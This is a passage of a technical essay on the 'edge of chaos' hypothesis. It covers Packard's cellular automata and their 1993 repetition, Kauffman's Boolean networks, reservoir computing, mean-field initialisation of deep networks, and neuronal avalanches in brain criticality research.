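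To locate the edge of chaos for rules of this size, he ran pairs of rows that differed slightly and measured how fast the difference spread, a rough counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent. Averaged over many rules, the speed was zero at very low and very high λ and greatest in the middle. The transition regions were centred on λ values of about 0.23 and 0.83. There are two regions because swapping ones and zeros turns a low λ into a high one. The values are only approximate, since by that symmetry they should add up to 1. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, a shorter companion paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, gives them as 0.25 and 0.80.

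Packard's populations started evenly spread over all values of λ and ended clustered around these two regions, which contained about two thirds of the final rules. He concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos. According to the companion paper, this was the only published experiment that directly linked λ with the ability to compute.

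### The repetition of 1993

Mitchell and colleagues gave a genetic algorithm the same task and the same kind of rule. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values and checked that small changes to them made no difference. Each population started with 100 rules spread evenly over λ. In every generation they tested all the rules on 300 new rows of 149 cells, half with a majority of ones and half with a majority of zeros. They ran each rule for about 320 steps on each row.

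A rule's score on a row was the share of cells that had the correct value at the end, and its fitness was its average score over the 300 rows. If a row started with a majority of ones, a rule that left 90 per cent ones would score 0.9, and random output would score about 0.5. The 50 fittest rules passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring with an average of 3.8 flipped digits replaced the rest.

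After 100 generations of 30 runs, the rules had clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57. Only 5 of the 3,000 final rules fell within the critical ranges where two thirds of Packard's had been. Fourteen runs ended at the lower peak and 16 at the higher. Extending 16 of the 30 runs by another 200 generations changed neither the pattern nor the best scores. The result also held under a stricter measure of fitness, which gave a rule credit only for getting every cell right.

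### Why good rules have a λ near one half

Mitchell and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this result. The task treats ones and zeros alike, so a good rule should not favour either. If λ is below one half, more than half of the entries in the rule table produce 0. The rule will then reduce the number of ones in some rows that have a majority of ones, possibly to less than half. If it handles the resulting row correctly, it will turn every cell to 0, which is the wrong answer for the original row.

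A rule with a λ of 0.23, for example, can't classify every row correctly. In a random row with about as many ones as zeros, all 128 neighbourhoods are about equally common, so after one step the share of ones is close to λ. A row of 149 cells with 75 ones will typically have only about 34 after one step. To classify this new row correctly, the rule must turn it entirely to zeros, but the original row had a majority of ones and should have ended as all ones.

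This argument starts from a desired overall behaviour and derives a property of the local rule. Loosemore thought that designers of complex systems could not reason in that direction. The argument establishes only roughly how many of the rule's 128 entries should be ones, so Mitchell and her colleagues used a guided search to find which entries those should be.

The argument is also only approximate for rules that make mistakes. The best evolved rules had fitness scores of 0.93 to 0.95 at λ values on either side of one half. Most of them used one of two strategies. In the first, the rule turns the row to zeros unless it contains a sufficiently large block of ones, which then grows until it fills the row. The second swaps ones and zeros. A low λ makes the first strategy safer because the rule is less likely to create a large block of ones by accident, and a high λ does the same for the second.

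These strategies treat a large block of ones as evidence that ones are in the majority. A row with a majority of ones usually contains such a block, but a long enough row may contain one even if most of its cells are zeros. On rows with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros, the evolved rules' performance fell sharply when the row length increased from 149 cells to 599 and 999.

Peter Gacs, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had already designed a rule that did better. They were studying how automata can compute reliably despite errors, and their rule had inspired Packard's choice of task. If a cell is 0, it takes the majority value among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to the left. If it is 1, it does the same to the right. The rule produces a 1 for 64 of the 128 possible neighbourhoods (16 with a 0 in the middle and 48 with a 1), so λ is exactly one half. It scored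 about 0.98 and kept its performance on longer rows, though it misclassified about 30 per cent of rows in which the numbers of 0s and 1s were almost equal.

A genetic algorithm drifts towards a λ of one half even without selection, because about 500 million times as many rules have 64 ones in their table (a λ of 0.5) as have 29 (a λ of 0.23). When Mitchell and colleagues chose the survivors at random, most of the population was near one half within ten generations. The early clustering in their main experiment is therefore weak evidence about which rules compute best. The later move to 0.43 and 0.57 is stronger evidence, because it went against the drift and so must have come from selection.

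### What may have produced Packard's peaks

Mitchell and colleagues did not know why Packard's results differed so much from theirs. They suspected features of his genetic algorithm that his paper didn't report, such as a much higher mutation rate and the regular addition of new random rules. These might have slowed the search and kept it from reaching the better rules near one half.

That explanation is incomplete. Random mutation alone pushes a population towards one half, and new rules spread over many values of λ should produce a broad scatter, not two peaks. Something must also have favoured low and high values. This may have happened in the first generation, when nearly all rules score about 0.5 and tiny differences determine which survive. If 51 per cent of the test rows have a majority of ones, a rule that turns every row to ones scores 0.51, while one that turns every row to zeros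 scores 0.49. The researchers avoided this bias by testing on exactly equal numbers of rows with a majority of ones and rows with a majority of zeros. They suggested that such an early imbalance, combined with the extra randomness, could have kept Packard's rules away from the middle.

Packard had not reported the fitness of the rules at his peaks, so readers of the paper couldn't tell whether they were better than the others. He told the researchers that none had matched the rule of Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin. Without evidence that the rules at the peaks performed well, their position can't show that computation is best there, regardless of why they ended up there.

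### What the failed repetition refutes

The rule of Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin is a counterexample to the hypothesis if the hypothesis is that any rule performing a complex computation must have a critical λ. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each task requires its own range of λ. Their task used a threshold of one half, and a different λ would suit a task with a different threshold, so no single task can show that one region of λ is good for computation in general.

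The failure counts more against λ than against the idea of an edge. The rule of Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin has a λ of one half, in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic, but it isn't chaotic. It always heads for one of two uniform patterns, which puts it in Wolfram's class 2, with the ordered rules. It sends signals along the row and takes as many as 320 steps to settle, so it does store, transmit and combine information. Langton's requirements can be right even though λ is a poor guide to which rules meet them.

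Packard's task also tested a different kind of computation from the one Langton had in mind. In the task, the rule is the program and any row can be the data. For Langton, the rule supplies the physics of a small world in which somebody could build a computer from a suitable starting pattern. Because of this mismatch, which Olbrich points out, the 1993 result doesn't directly refute Langton, but his version still lacks an experimental test. Mitchell and colleagues also question how much that version matters. Being able in principle to build a computer inside a model of turbulence doesn't make the model more useful, and nobody would solve a practical problem such as face recognition by building a computer out of gliders.

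They were equally sceptical of the claim that chaotic automata can't compute. James Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed a way to filter out the random-looking background of some automata, which revealed "particles" that moved and collided like the structures in class 4. Whether an automaton looks chaotic can therefore depend on the statistics an observer uses. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, later used particles to explain the strategies of evolved automata.

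The best support for a link between computation and the edge of chaos comes from simpler systems. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, Crutchfield and Young (1990) examined how much memory an observer needs to describe a system's output. In the logistic map, a population that repeats every four years can be described with a short list of values. A series of coin tosses takes no memory to describe statistically, since each toss is independent of the last. At the onset of chaos, near r = 3.57, they found that the kind of machine needed to describe the sequence changes abruptly. This is a precise result about a real transition, but it measures the structure of the output, not whether the system can solve problems.

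The 1993 experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that evolution leads some systems to the edge of chaos. *Dynamical criticality* (2015), a review, concludes from this and later work that evolved automata don't necessarily reach the edge, and that the outcome may depend on the algorithm and the measure of fitness.

### Kauffman's random Boolean networks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman reached a similar hypothesis from a model of genes. In his random Boolean networks, each unit stands for a gene that is either on (1) or off (0). It receives inputs from K units chosen at random, and its own rule table uses them to determine whether it is on at the next step. The modeller sets each entry in the table to 1 with probability p, and to 0 otherwise. The connections and tables then stay fixed, so the units interact but don't adapt.

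Unlike λ, the model comes with a formula for the boundary, as long as the network is large. Suppose somebody flips one unit. On average it supplies an input to K others, and each of these now uses a different entry of its table. The old entry is 1 and the new one 0 with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The unit's next state therefore changes with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, one flip causes 2Kp(1 − p) further flips, and the boundary is where this number equals one:

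2Kp(1 − p) = 1.

If one flip causes fewer than one further flip on average, a disturbance tends to die out and the network is ordered. If it causes more than one, the disturbance tends to spread and the network is chaotic. When p = 1/2, the average is K/2, so the critical number of inputs is two. With one input per unit, a flip causes half a flip on average, and the disturbance soon disappears. With three inputs, it causes one and a half, so after ten steps one flip grows to about 58 in a large enough network. A modeller can bring a network with three inputs back to the boundary by making the tables more one-sided, with a p of about 0.21 or 0.79.

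This is a mean-field calculation, because it replaces each unit's particular connections with an average. It derives an overall property of a large nonlinear system from its local rules, but the result is statistical and doesn't predict which units will change. It also relies on the wiring being random. With seven inputs, the condition puts the boundary at p values of about 0.08 and 0.92, whereas Packard's transition regions in automata with seven-cell neighbourhoods were centred on 0.23 and 0.83. This is partly because neighbouring cells share most of their connections, so the effects of adjacent changes overlap instead of multiplying.

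According to Olbrich's summary, Kauffman claimed that evolution drives living systems to the edge of chaos because they are especially adaptable there. The reasoning is that a mutation in a very ordered network usually changes too little for natural selection to act on, while in a chaotic network it changes so much that it destroys what worked before. In networks between these extremes, some mutations have small effects and a few have large ones, so improvements can build up.

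The formula doesn't prove this. It describes the effect of flipping a unit once, whereas a mutation permanently alters a connection or a table. A mutation that causes many flips is likely to have a large effect, but whether the effect helps the organism depends on what the genes do, which the formula doesn't cover. The formula also doesn't show that real cells are near the boundary, because real gene networks are not wired at random.

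### Shalizi's objection

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Edge of Chaos* that the evolutionary claim is mistaken about what natural selection rewards. In his view, nervous systems, immune systems and gene networks evolved to produce actions that help the organism survive and reproduce, not to pass information around or to be flexible in some abstract sense. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which benefits from being able to digest lactose when no other food is available. The amount of information flowing through its gene network matters only insofar as it supports useful abilities like this one.

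The 1993 experiment fits this objection well. Selection rewarded rules for classifying rows, and the populations moved to the values of λ that helped with that task. A defender of Kauffman could reply that useful responses sometimes need a lot of information flow, especially if an organism faces many different conditions. Shalizi accepts that the edge may have striking properties that living things often exploit, even if the general argument for it is wrong. But the defender then has to show what each organism gains from being at the edge.

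Finding a gene network at the boundary wouldn't show that it was selected for being there, because it could have got there for another reason. Suppose that every unit in a random network follows the logic of the lactose example: it turns on only if one input (lactose) is on and the other (better food) is off. Let x be the share of units that are on. Flipping the lactose input changes the result only if the food input is off, which has probability 1 − x. Flipping the food input changes the result only if the lactose input is on, which has probability x. Each unit feeds two others on average, one in each role, so one flip causes an average of (1 − x) + x = 1 further flip. The network is therefore exactly critical, even if its rule was chosen only because it is a sensible response to food.

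## Whether artificial networks work best at the edge of chaos

Kauffman wired his networks at random, and engineers do something similar with two kinds of artificial network. In a reservoir, the connections between units keep their random weights, and engineers train only the output layer. In a deep feedforward network, the weights start out random, and training changes all of them. Researchers have claimed that in both cases the random weights should put the network at the edge of chaos. The claim holds up better for deep networks, where it is also more modest.

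### How a recurrent network becomes chaotic

A recurrent network contains loops, so activity can keep circulating after the input has stopped. *Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988) analyses a large recurrent network with random connections, in which each unit's effect on another is independent of the effect in the other direction. The gain determines how strongly the units drive one another. The paper's mean-field theory, which is exact for infinitely many units, predicts that the network settles into a stationary state below a critical gain and becomes chaotic above it.

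A simplified version that updates in steps shows why. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped function that hardly changes small numbers and levels off at 1 and −1. The weights have an average of zero and a variance of g²/N, where N is the number of units and g is the gain. The mean square of the units' total inputs is then g² times the mean square of their activity. Since tanh never makes a number larger, activity must fade if g is below 1. With a gain of 0.9, the mean square falls by at least 19 per cent a step, and at most 1.5 per cent of it is left after 20 steps. If g is above 1, weak activity grows until tanh levels it off. Chaos needs both the growth, which pulls nearby states apart, and the levelling off, which keeps them within bounds.

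Sompolinsky and his colleagues also calculated the Lyapunov exponent, which in their model rises gradually from zero as the gain passes the critical value. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) shows that the change is abrupt if tanh is replaced by a function that is steeper on either side of zero than at zero. So a designer can't make such a network only slightly chaotic by setting the gain just above the boundary.

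### Why a reservoir might need the edge

A reservoir receives a signal one value at a time, and its output is a weighted sum of the units' activities. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* that this lets the system be trained with little computation. A standard formula gives the best output weights directly, whereas adjusting the weights inside a recurrent network takes a great deal of computation. Because only the output weights are trained, the random network must already contain any information about past inputs that the output layer needs.

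A single unit shows how connection strength affects memory. Suppose that at each step its new state is its old state multiplied by a connection strength a, plus the latest input. An input from k steps ago then has a weight of aᵏ. If a is 0.5, an input from ten steps ago has a weight of about 0.001, and if a is 0.95, about 0.6. If a is 1, inputs never fade, and above 1 the oldest inputs outweigh the newest. Memory that still fades is therefore longest when a is just below the boundary at 1.

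In 2004, Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger tested whether this helps with computation. They fed streams of random bits into random networks of simple on-off units. In one task, the output layer had to report whether the number of ones among three successive bits was odd, at various delays after the bits arrived. The task needs memory because the bits have gone, and it needs nonlinearity because no weighted sum of the three bits can give the answer. Bertschinger and Natschläger measured how much information the output gave about the right answer and added this up over the delays. The networks did best near the calculated boundary, and the researchers concluded that complex computation on a changing input was possible only there.

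### Carroll's counterexamples

Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, doubted that the rule was general, because most of the supporting simulations used tanh units. He built reservoirs of 100 units with a cubic response instead. Many such reservoirs never become chaotic; beyond a certain setting, their values instead grow without bound. He therefore called the boundary the edge of stability (other researchers use the same phrase for an effect in neural network training).

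His input was one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, and the reservoir had to reproduce another. With some settings, the error was smallest just before the reservoir became unstable, but with others it grew as the reservoir approached instability.

The cause in the second case was poor synchronisation. A reservoir is useful for this task if the state of the Lorenz system determines the state of the reservoir in a regular way. Close to the edge, differences inside the reservoir faded more slowly than some of the differences inside the Lorenz system. The reservoir's signals then became more complicated than the system that drove them, with a fractal dimension above the Lorenz system's 2.06, and the output layer could no longer fit the target well. Carroll had already described this mechanism in *Dimension of Reservoir Computers* (2019).

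He also tested one reservoir on two tasks. It did best at the edge with the Lorenz signal, but some way below the edge with a signal from a faster-changing model, even though synchronisation improved closer to the edge. The reservoir's memory grew longer near the edge, so it reacted too slowly to follow the faster signal. The single unit also reacts more slowly as its memory grows longer. The latest input supplies half of the total weight when a is 0.5, but only a twentieth when a is 0.95.

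In all these simulations the reservoir's activity was most varied at the edge, so variety alone does not reliably predict performance. Some reservoirs became unstable while their average Lyapunov exponent was still negative, because a short burst of growth was enough to send their values to infinity. An engineer who relies on the average could therefore make a reservoir unstable.

Carroll found his examples by trying random settings until he had reservoirs of both kinds. They refute the general rule but don't show how often it fails. He also tested only signal fitting, not classification. Jalan and colleagues accept his conclusion in their review. That conclusion matters most to people who build reservoirs from physical devices, since they can often adjust the settings only within a narrow range. Carroll pointed this out in *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*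 (2019), where he had found that performance at the edge could be the best or poor, depending on the other settings.

### Why the input moves the boundary

A network's input affects its stability as well as the difficulty of its task. The slope of tanh is 1 when a unit's total input is zero, but only about 0.01 when the total is 3. A strong input can push many units onto the flat parts of the curve, where small differences shrink. A network that is chaotic without input may therefore be stable while receiving it.

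For this reason Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026), in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, measured the Lyapunov exponent with the input switched on. They fed a weak Lorenz signal into a reservoir of 2,000 tanh units and gradually raised the gain. The reservoir had to predict the next value of the signal, recall earlier values and calculate a weighted average of past values. On all three tasks, the maximum error was lowest in a narrow range where the exponent was just below zero.

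They explain this with a theorem about what a reservoir can compute. Suppose the output layer can use powers and products of the units' activities as well as sums. A fixed reservoir can then approximate any continuous function of its input history if and only if it keeps different groups of similar histories apart. When the gain is low, the effect of older inputs fades, so histories with the same recent inputs lead to almost the same state. In the chaotic range, stretching and folding can bring unrelated histories close together. At very high gains, the units stay near 1 or −1 and hardly respond to the input. Just below the boundary, the reservoir avoids all three problems.

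The theorem doesn't include a boundary between order and chaos. Roig and colleagues connect it to that boundary by a plausible argument and by simulating a representative reservoir with one kind of input, the Lorenz signal. This is also the input for which Carroll's two-job reservoir did best at the edge. A fast-changing signal would be a harder test.

Recent work on reservoirs that compute with light has the same difficulty. *Design principles for optoelectronic light-scattering reservoir computing at the edge of chaos* (2026) reports the best performance near the boundary, and counts light as the third physical medium to confirm the hypothesis. It locates the boundary by the exponent without input. *Edge of Stability in Nonlinear Photonic Reservoirs* (2026) compares the exponents with and without input. When the researchers varied one parameter, the reservoir did best where it was most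 stable under input, although it was chaotic without input. When they varied another, it did best near the transition to chaos. They conclude that marginal stability under input is a universal design principle, but the first result fits this poorly, because the reservoir did best at the most stable value in the range.

Two teams can therefore both report an optimum "at the edge" and mean different settings. The hypothesis is testable only if it specifies the input and the exponent in advance. Even with both specified, the task may favour a shorter memory than the network has at the edge. For reservoirs, the boundary is a sensible place to start searching for good settings.

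### How a signal changes from layer to layer

A deep feedforward network has no loops, so a signal passes through each layer once and depth takes the place of time. Ben Poole and colleagues in 2016, and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues in 2017, worked out what happens to a signal when all the weights are still random. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) restates and extends their theory.

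Suppose each layer has N units. Every weight is a random number with an average of zero and a variance of w/N, and every bias, a constant added to a unit's total input, has a variance of b. Let z be a unit's total input and φ the nonlinear function that turns it into the unit's activity. To find the mean square of z in the next layer, square the sum of the weighted activities and average over the random weights. The products of different weights average to zero, so only the squares remain:

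qₗ₊₁ = w·E[φ(z)²] + b.

Here qₗ is the mean square of the total inputs in layer l, and E is the average over z, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance qₗ. The bell curve is justified because z is the sum of many small, independent contributions. In tanh networks, q settles at a steady value after some layers.

Now change the network's input very slightly. If a unit's total input changes by a small amount δ, its activity changes by about φ′(z)·δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Squaring and averaging as before shows that each layer multiplies the squared change by

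χ = w·E[φ′(z)²].

A small difference between two inputs therefore shrinks if χ is below 1, grows if χ is above 1 and keeps its size if χ equals 1. The Lyapunov exponent per layer is half the natural logarithm of χ, so it is zero when χ equals 1. The calculation resembles the one for Kauffman's networks, with χ in place of the average number of further flips.

In a tanh network without biases, the signal fades to nothing if w is 0.5. All the slopes are then close to 1 and χ is 0.5, so the network is in the ordered phase. If w is 4, solving the equations numerically gives a steady q of about 2.1 and a χ of about 1.36, so the network is in the chaotic phase. A tiny squared difference grows several hundredfold in 20 layers and stops growing only when it becomes too large for the calculation to apply.

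A deep enough network learns badly in both phases. In the ordered phase, the last layer receives almost the same signal whatever picture the network is shown. In the chaotic phase, two nearly identical pictures of the digit 7 produce very different signals, so what the network learns about one helps little with the other.

The error signal that guides training has the same problem. It travels back from the last layer to the first through the same weights and slopes, and each layer also multiplies its square by χ on average. The early layers therefore receive almost no signal in an ordered network and far too strong a signal in a chaotic one.

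For tanh networks, the boundary is the line of weight and bias variances where χ equals 1. It starts at a weight variance of 1 with no biases, and the weight variance rises along it as the bias variance increases. For example, at a bias variance of 0.09, the weight variance is about 1.95.

### The arithmetic with ReLU units

χ is easiest to calculate for rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative totals with zero and leave positive totals unchanged. Their slope is therefore 0 for negative totals and 1 for positive ones. The totals follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half of them are positive, the mean squared slope is 1/2, and χ is w/2.

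| Weight variance | χ | Squared perturbation after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | About 6 ten-millionths of its original size |
| 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | About 70,000 times its original size |

The deeper the network, the more accurate the setting has to be. With three layers, almost any reasonable value of χ will do. To keep the squared perturbation within a factor of ten of its original size, χ must lie between about 0.955 and 1.047 with 50 layers, and between 0.998 and 1.002 with 1,000 layers.

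*Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that the critical weight variance of 2 is the same as in He initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights for ReLU networks. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed it in 2015 to keep signals from growing or shrinking. The two conditions coincide because, without biases, a ReLU layer also multiplies the squared signal by w/2.

This also means that a ReLU network with a χ of 1.25 isn't chaotic in the full sense, because it has nothing like tanh to keep its signal within bounds.

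### Very deep networks and other ways to train them

Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of an image and units at different positions share the same weights. In 2018 they reported training such networks with 10,000 layers just by choosing the right starting weights. A χ of 1 preserves the size of a small change only on average, so some changes can still grow while others vanish. Xiao and colleagues therefore combined a χ of 1 with orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of every signal they multiply.

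The result showed that the theory works, but engineers already had other ways to train very deep networks. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can pass through even if the layer contributes little. If the layer alone would multiply a squared perturbation by c, and its weights are random with an average of zero, the layer and the connection together multiply it by 1 + c, so the perturbation can no longer vanish but can still grow. Over 50 layers, the squared perturbation grows more than a trillionfold with a c of 0.75, but less than threefold with a c of 0.02. Engineers can limit this growth by keeping c small or by using normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size.

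These methods made the exact weight variance much less important, though researchers still had to choose a scale. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) studied ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections and normalisation. The normalisation includes a factor that multiplies the rescaled signals. They found that the activity of untrained ResNets changed sharply when this factor was about 1. Other researchers had already found that ResNets train well with factors between about 0.1 and 1, and worse above 1 or below about 0.05. The good range lies mostly below the transition, so the transition looks more like an upper limit than an optimum.

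### Why a χ of 1 is not enough

Recent theory has concentrated on plain networks, where starting weights matter most. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units to recognise handwritten digits. The networks learned well near the end of the boundary where biases are zero, but poorly along most of the rest of it. With a bias variance of about 0.006, they didn't learn at any of the weight variances tested.

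Ghavasieh and colleagues propose a different guide, the susceptibility, which measures how much the signal's strength responds to a small change in the weight variance. As they increased the biases, the peak in susceptibility moved to larger weight variances, and so did the point at which training began to succeed. The correlation between the two positions was 0.98 for the digits and 0.99 for a set of small colour photographs. These correlations are limited evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily with the biases will be strongly correlated. But the peak also becomes lower as the biases grow, while the range of trainable settings becomes narrower, and the original boundary doesn't explain that.

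They also found that when they raised the size of the input from 0.1 to 1.7, the weight variance that gave the clearest signs of a critical point rose from about 1.005 to 1.05. As with reservoirs, a designer can't find the best setting from the network alone.

Caesar suggests another reason why networks on the boundary may train badly. A χ of 1 preserves only very small differences. Larger ones shrink a little at every layer because tanh is curved, and the effect is stronger when the signal is larger. Let ε be 1 minus the correlation between the signals from two inputs, so that ε is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for unrelated ones. On the boundary, after l layers,

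ε = ε₀ / (1 + κ·ε₀·l),

where ε₀ is the initial value and κ is about twice the square of the steady signal size q, as long as q is small. Suppose q is 0.1, which makes κ about 0.02. After 100 layers, an ε of 1 has shrunk to 0.33 but an ε of 0.01 is still 0.0098. The first was 100 times the second and is now only 34 times as large. In a deep enough network, all pairs of inputs end up about equally similar.

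Moving along the boundary towards larger biases makes the signal larger, so this compression may be why the networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues failed there. A very small signal avoids compression, but it keeps tanh on the nearly straight part of its curve, so the network is almost linear. Caesar therefore recommends the largest signal that the network's depth allows. Based on his measurements, q should be about 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

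The width of the network matters too, because mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a finite network, each layer multiplies a squared perturbation by a factor that varies at random around χ. As with the gambler's coin tosses, the typical result is then lower than the average. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the squared perturbation averaged over many networks doesn't change, but a network with 50 layers of each kind keeps only about 61 per cent of it. A typical network therefore needs slightly larger weights than mean-field theory predicts to preserve small differences. For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar calculates that the weight variance should rise by about 8/N, or 0.12 for layers of 64 units.

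This helps settle a disagreement. Some theorists had calculated that finite width doesn't move the boundary, while simulations showed that it does. According to Caesar, the theorists were averaging over many networks, while the simulations followed single ones. Someone who trains one network needs the typical value rather than the average.

Caesar tested the theory by training tanh networks with 64 units per layer on handwritten digits for two passes through the data. He used no residual connections or normalisation, and trained 100 networks for each entry in this table.

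| Starting weights | Accuracy with 32 layers | Accuracy with 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Default of the PyTorch software (w = 1/3) | 11% | 11% |
| LeCun's rule (w = 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He's rule (w = 2) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Mean-field boundary, with q chosen for the depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| The same, corrected for width | 95.2% | 90.3% |

An accuracy of 11 per cent is about what guessing would achieve with ten digits. With a weight variance of 1/3, χ can't exceed 1/3, so 32 layers shrink a squared perturbation by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. The He initialisation rule, which is meant for ReLU units, puts a tanh network in the chaotic phase. This does little harm at 32 layers but a great deal at 96.

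LeCun's rule lies exactly on the mean-field boundary, at the end where biases are zero, yet most of the 96-layer networks that used it did badly. The signal fades at that end, and finite width makes it fade faster. Once q suited the depth, correcting for width made little difference to accuracy, and the gap between 89.3 and 90.3 per cent is within the statistical error. Most of the improvement came from choosing a good point on the boundary and adjusting the first layer so that the signal started at its steady size.

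ReLU networks have only one critical setting, so a designer can't move them to a better one. At 96 layers, they reached 49 per cent with He's rule and 48 per cent with a version corrected for width. Networks of leaky ReLU units, which pass on a fraction of each negative total, reached 92.5 per cent when Caesar chose the fraction to suit the depth. That figure excludes 21 of the 100 networks, whose training broke down. With smaller learning steps, all 100 trained and averaged 91 per cent. Compression is the more likely cause of the ReLU networks' failure, since correcting for width didn't help and using units closer to linear did.

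These results come from a single-author preprint that tested narrow networks on small images. With orthogonal weights, 96-layer tanh networks reached 94.3 per cent under a standard rule and 95.5 per cent on the boundary. The exact position relative to the boundary matters less when the weights preserve the length of signals.

### A design rule derived from the wanted behaviour

Mean-field theory lets designers of deep networks start from a property they want the whole network to have, that small differences between inputs survive many layers, and derive the variance of the individual weights from it. Loosemore thought designers of complex systems would be unable to make this kind of derivation. The units are nonlinear and a network may contain millions of weights, but designers don't need to follow any of them, because the weights are random and independent and their combined effect is close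 to an average.

The theory also explains why the boundary is useful, which Packard's experiment with cellular automata did not. A network can learn only if signals get through it in both directions, and χ measures whether they do. This makes the rule precise enough for tests to prove it wrong. Where it failed, as with LeCun's rule at 96 layers, further analysis showed what the first calculation had left out.

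But the rule concerns whether a network can be trained, not whether it will be intelligent. The same starting weights would work equally well for teaching a network to recognise digits or to repeat a list of wrong answers. A shallow network can learn without these weights, and residual connections and normalisation let deep networks learn without such careful tuning. Loosemore could also object that an untrained network isn't yet a complex adaptive system. Its weights adapt to the data and to one another only during training, and this breaks the calculation's assumption that they are independent. Ghavasieh and colleagues don't generally expect trained networks to stay near a critical point.

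## Whether brains and trained models operate near a critical point

Starting weights near a critical point can help a deep network learn, but training then changes the weights. The brain also keeps changing as it learns, yet many neuroscientists think it stays near a critical point, an idea called the criticality hypothesis. Some researchers now use the measurements behind this hypothesis to argue that successful artificial networks also work near a critical point.

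### Why a branching ratio of 1 produces bursts of every size

A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses that can make other neurons fire. The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of units that one active unit activates. It resembles χ in an untrained deep network, but it tracks activity rather than the difference between two signals. Activity tends to die out when σ is below 1 and grow when σ is above 1. This boundary need not coincide with the edge of chaos.

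Suppose that each active neuron activates two others with probability p and otherwise none, so that σ = 2p. A burst of 2k + 1 neurons then contains k neurons that activated two others and k + 1 that activated none. For large k, there are about 4ᵏ/(√π·k^(3/2)) ways to arrange them, so the probability of a burst of this size is about

(1 − p)/√π · [4p(1 − p)]ᵏ / k^(3/2).

If p is 0.5, σ is 1 and the square bracket equals 1. The probability of a burst then falls with its size as a power law with an exponent of 3/2, so a burst ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, whatever the starting size. If p is 0.4, σ is 0.8 and the bracket is 0.96, which shrinks rapidly when multiplied by itself hundreds of times. The chance that a burst involves more than 1,000 neurons is about 2.5 per cent when σ is 1, but about one in a trillion when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1.2, a third of all bursts would never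 stop in an unlimited network.

The durations of bursts also follow a power law at a ratio of 1. *Criticality and universality in neuronal cultures during “up” and “down” states* gives the standard exponents as 1.5 for size and 2 for duration. The two are linked. If the average size of a burst grows as its duration to the power γ, then

γ = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1).

Here γ is 1/0.5 = 2, so bursts that last twice as long are four times as large on average.

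### The recordings of 2003

Beggs and Plenz (2003), in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits*, looked for such bursts in living tissue and called them neuronal avalanches. According to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, they placed tissue from the somatosensory cortex of rats, which processes touch, on an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes. Each electrode picked up the combined electrical signal of the neurons around it. Some of the tissue had matured in culture and was active by itself. The rest were slices that stayed silent until the researchers added two drugs.

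Beggs and Plenz divided the recordings into short time bins. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of active bins with a silent bin before and after it. The number of electrodes active in an avalanche followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, up to a limit set by the size of the array. On average, activity in one region led to activity in one other region.

These two results agree with the same theory, so they are better evidence than a power law alone. But an array of about 60 electrodes can show a power law only from one electrode to about 60, a short range. The tissue also received no signals from eyes, skin or other brain areas, so the experiment couldn't show how a working brain behaves.

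### What a brain might gain

One proposed benefit of operating near a critical point is a wide dynamic range, the range of stimulus strengths that a network can tell apart. Researchers usually measure it from the strength that produces 10 per cent of the maximum response to the strength that produces 90 per cent.

A calculation shows why a branching ratio (σ) of 1 might help. Let A be the share of neurons that are active, and s the share that a stimulus activates at each step. If σ is below 1, activity settles where A = σA + s, so A = s/(1 − σ). The response is proportional to the stimulus, so a ninefold increase in the stimulus raises the share of active neurons from 10 to 90 per cent.

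At a ratio of 1, that equation has no solution. Activity grows until enough signals are lost on neurons that are already firing and can't be activated again. If this loss is c·A² for some constant c, activity settles where A = A + s − c·A², so A = √(s/c). The stimulus must grow 81-fold to take the response from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum. If the ratio is above 1, the network is active even without a stimulus, which hides faint signals.

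Osame Kinouchi and Mauro Copelli reported this advantage in model networks in 2006, and Woodrow Shew and colleagues reported it in cortical tissue in 2009. Other studies have found that networks with avalanches transmit and store more information.

In the opinion paper *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026), Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra object that these studies mostly show good performance and power laws occurring together, which doesn't establish that a critical point is needed. They also doubt that a brain has to maximise such abilities. It may only need to be good enough at a task, after which saving energy may matter more. This resembles Shalizi's objection that natural selection favours useful actions, not information flow for its own sake.

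### Power laws without a critical point

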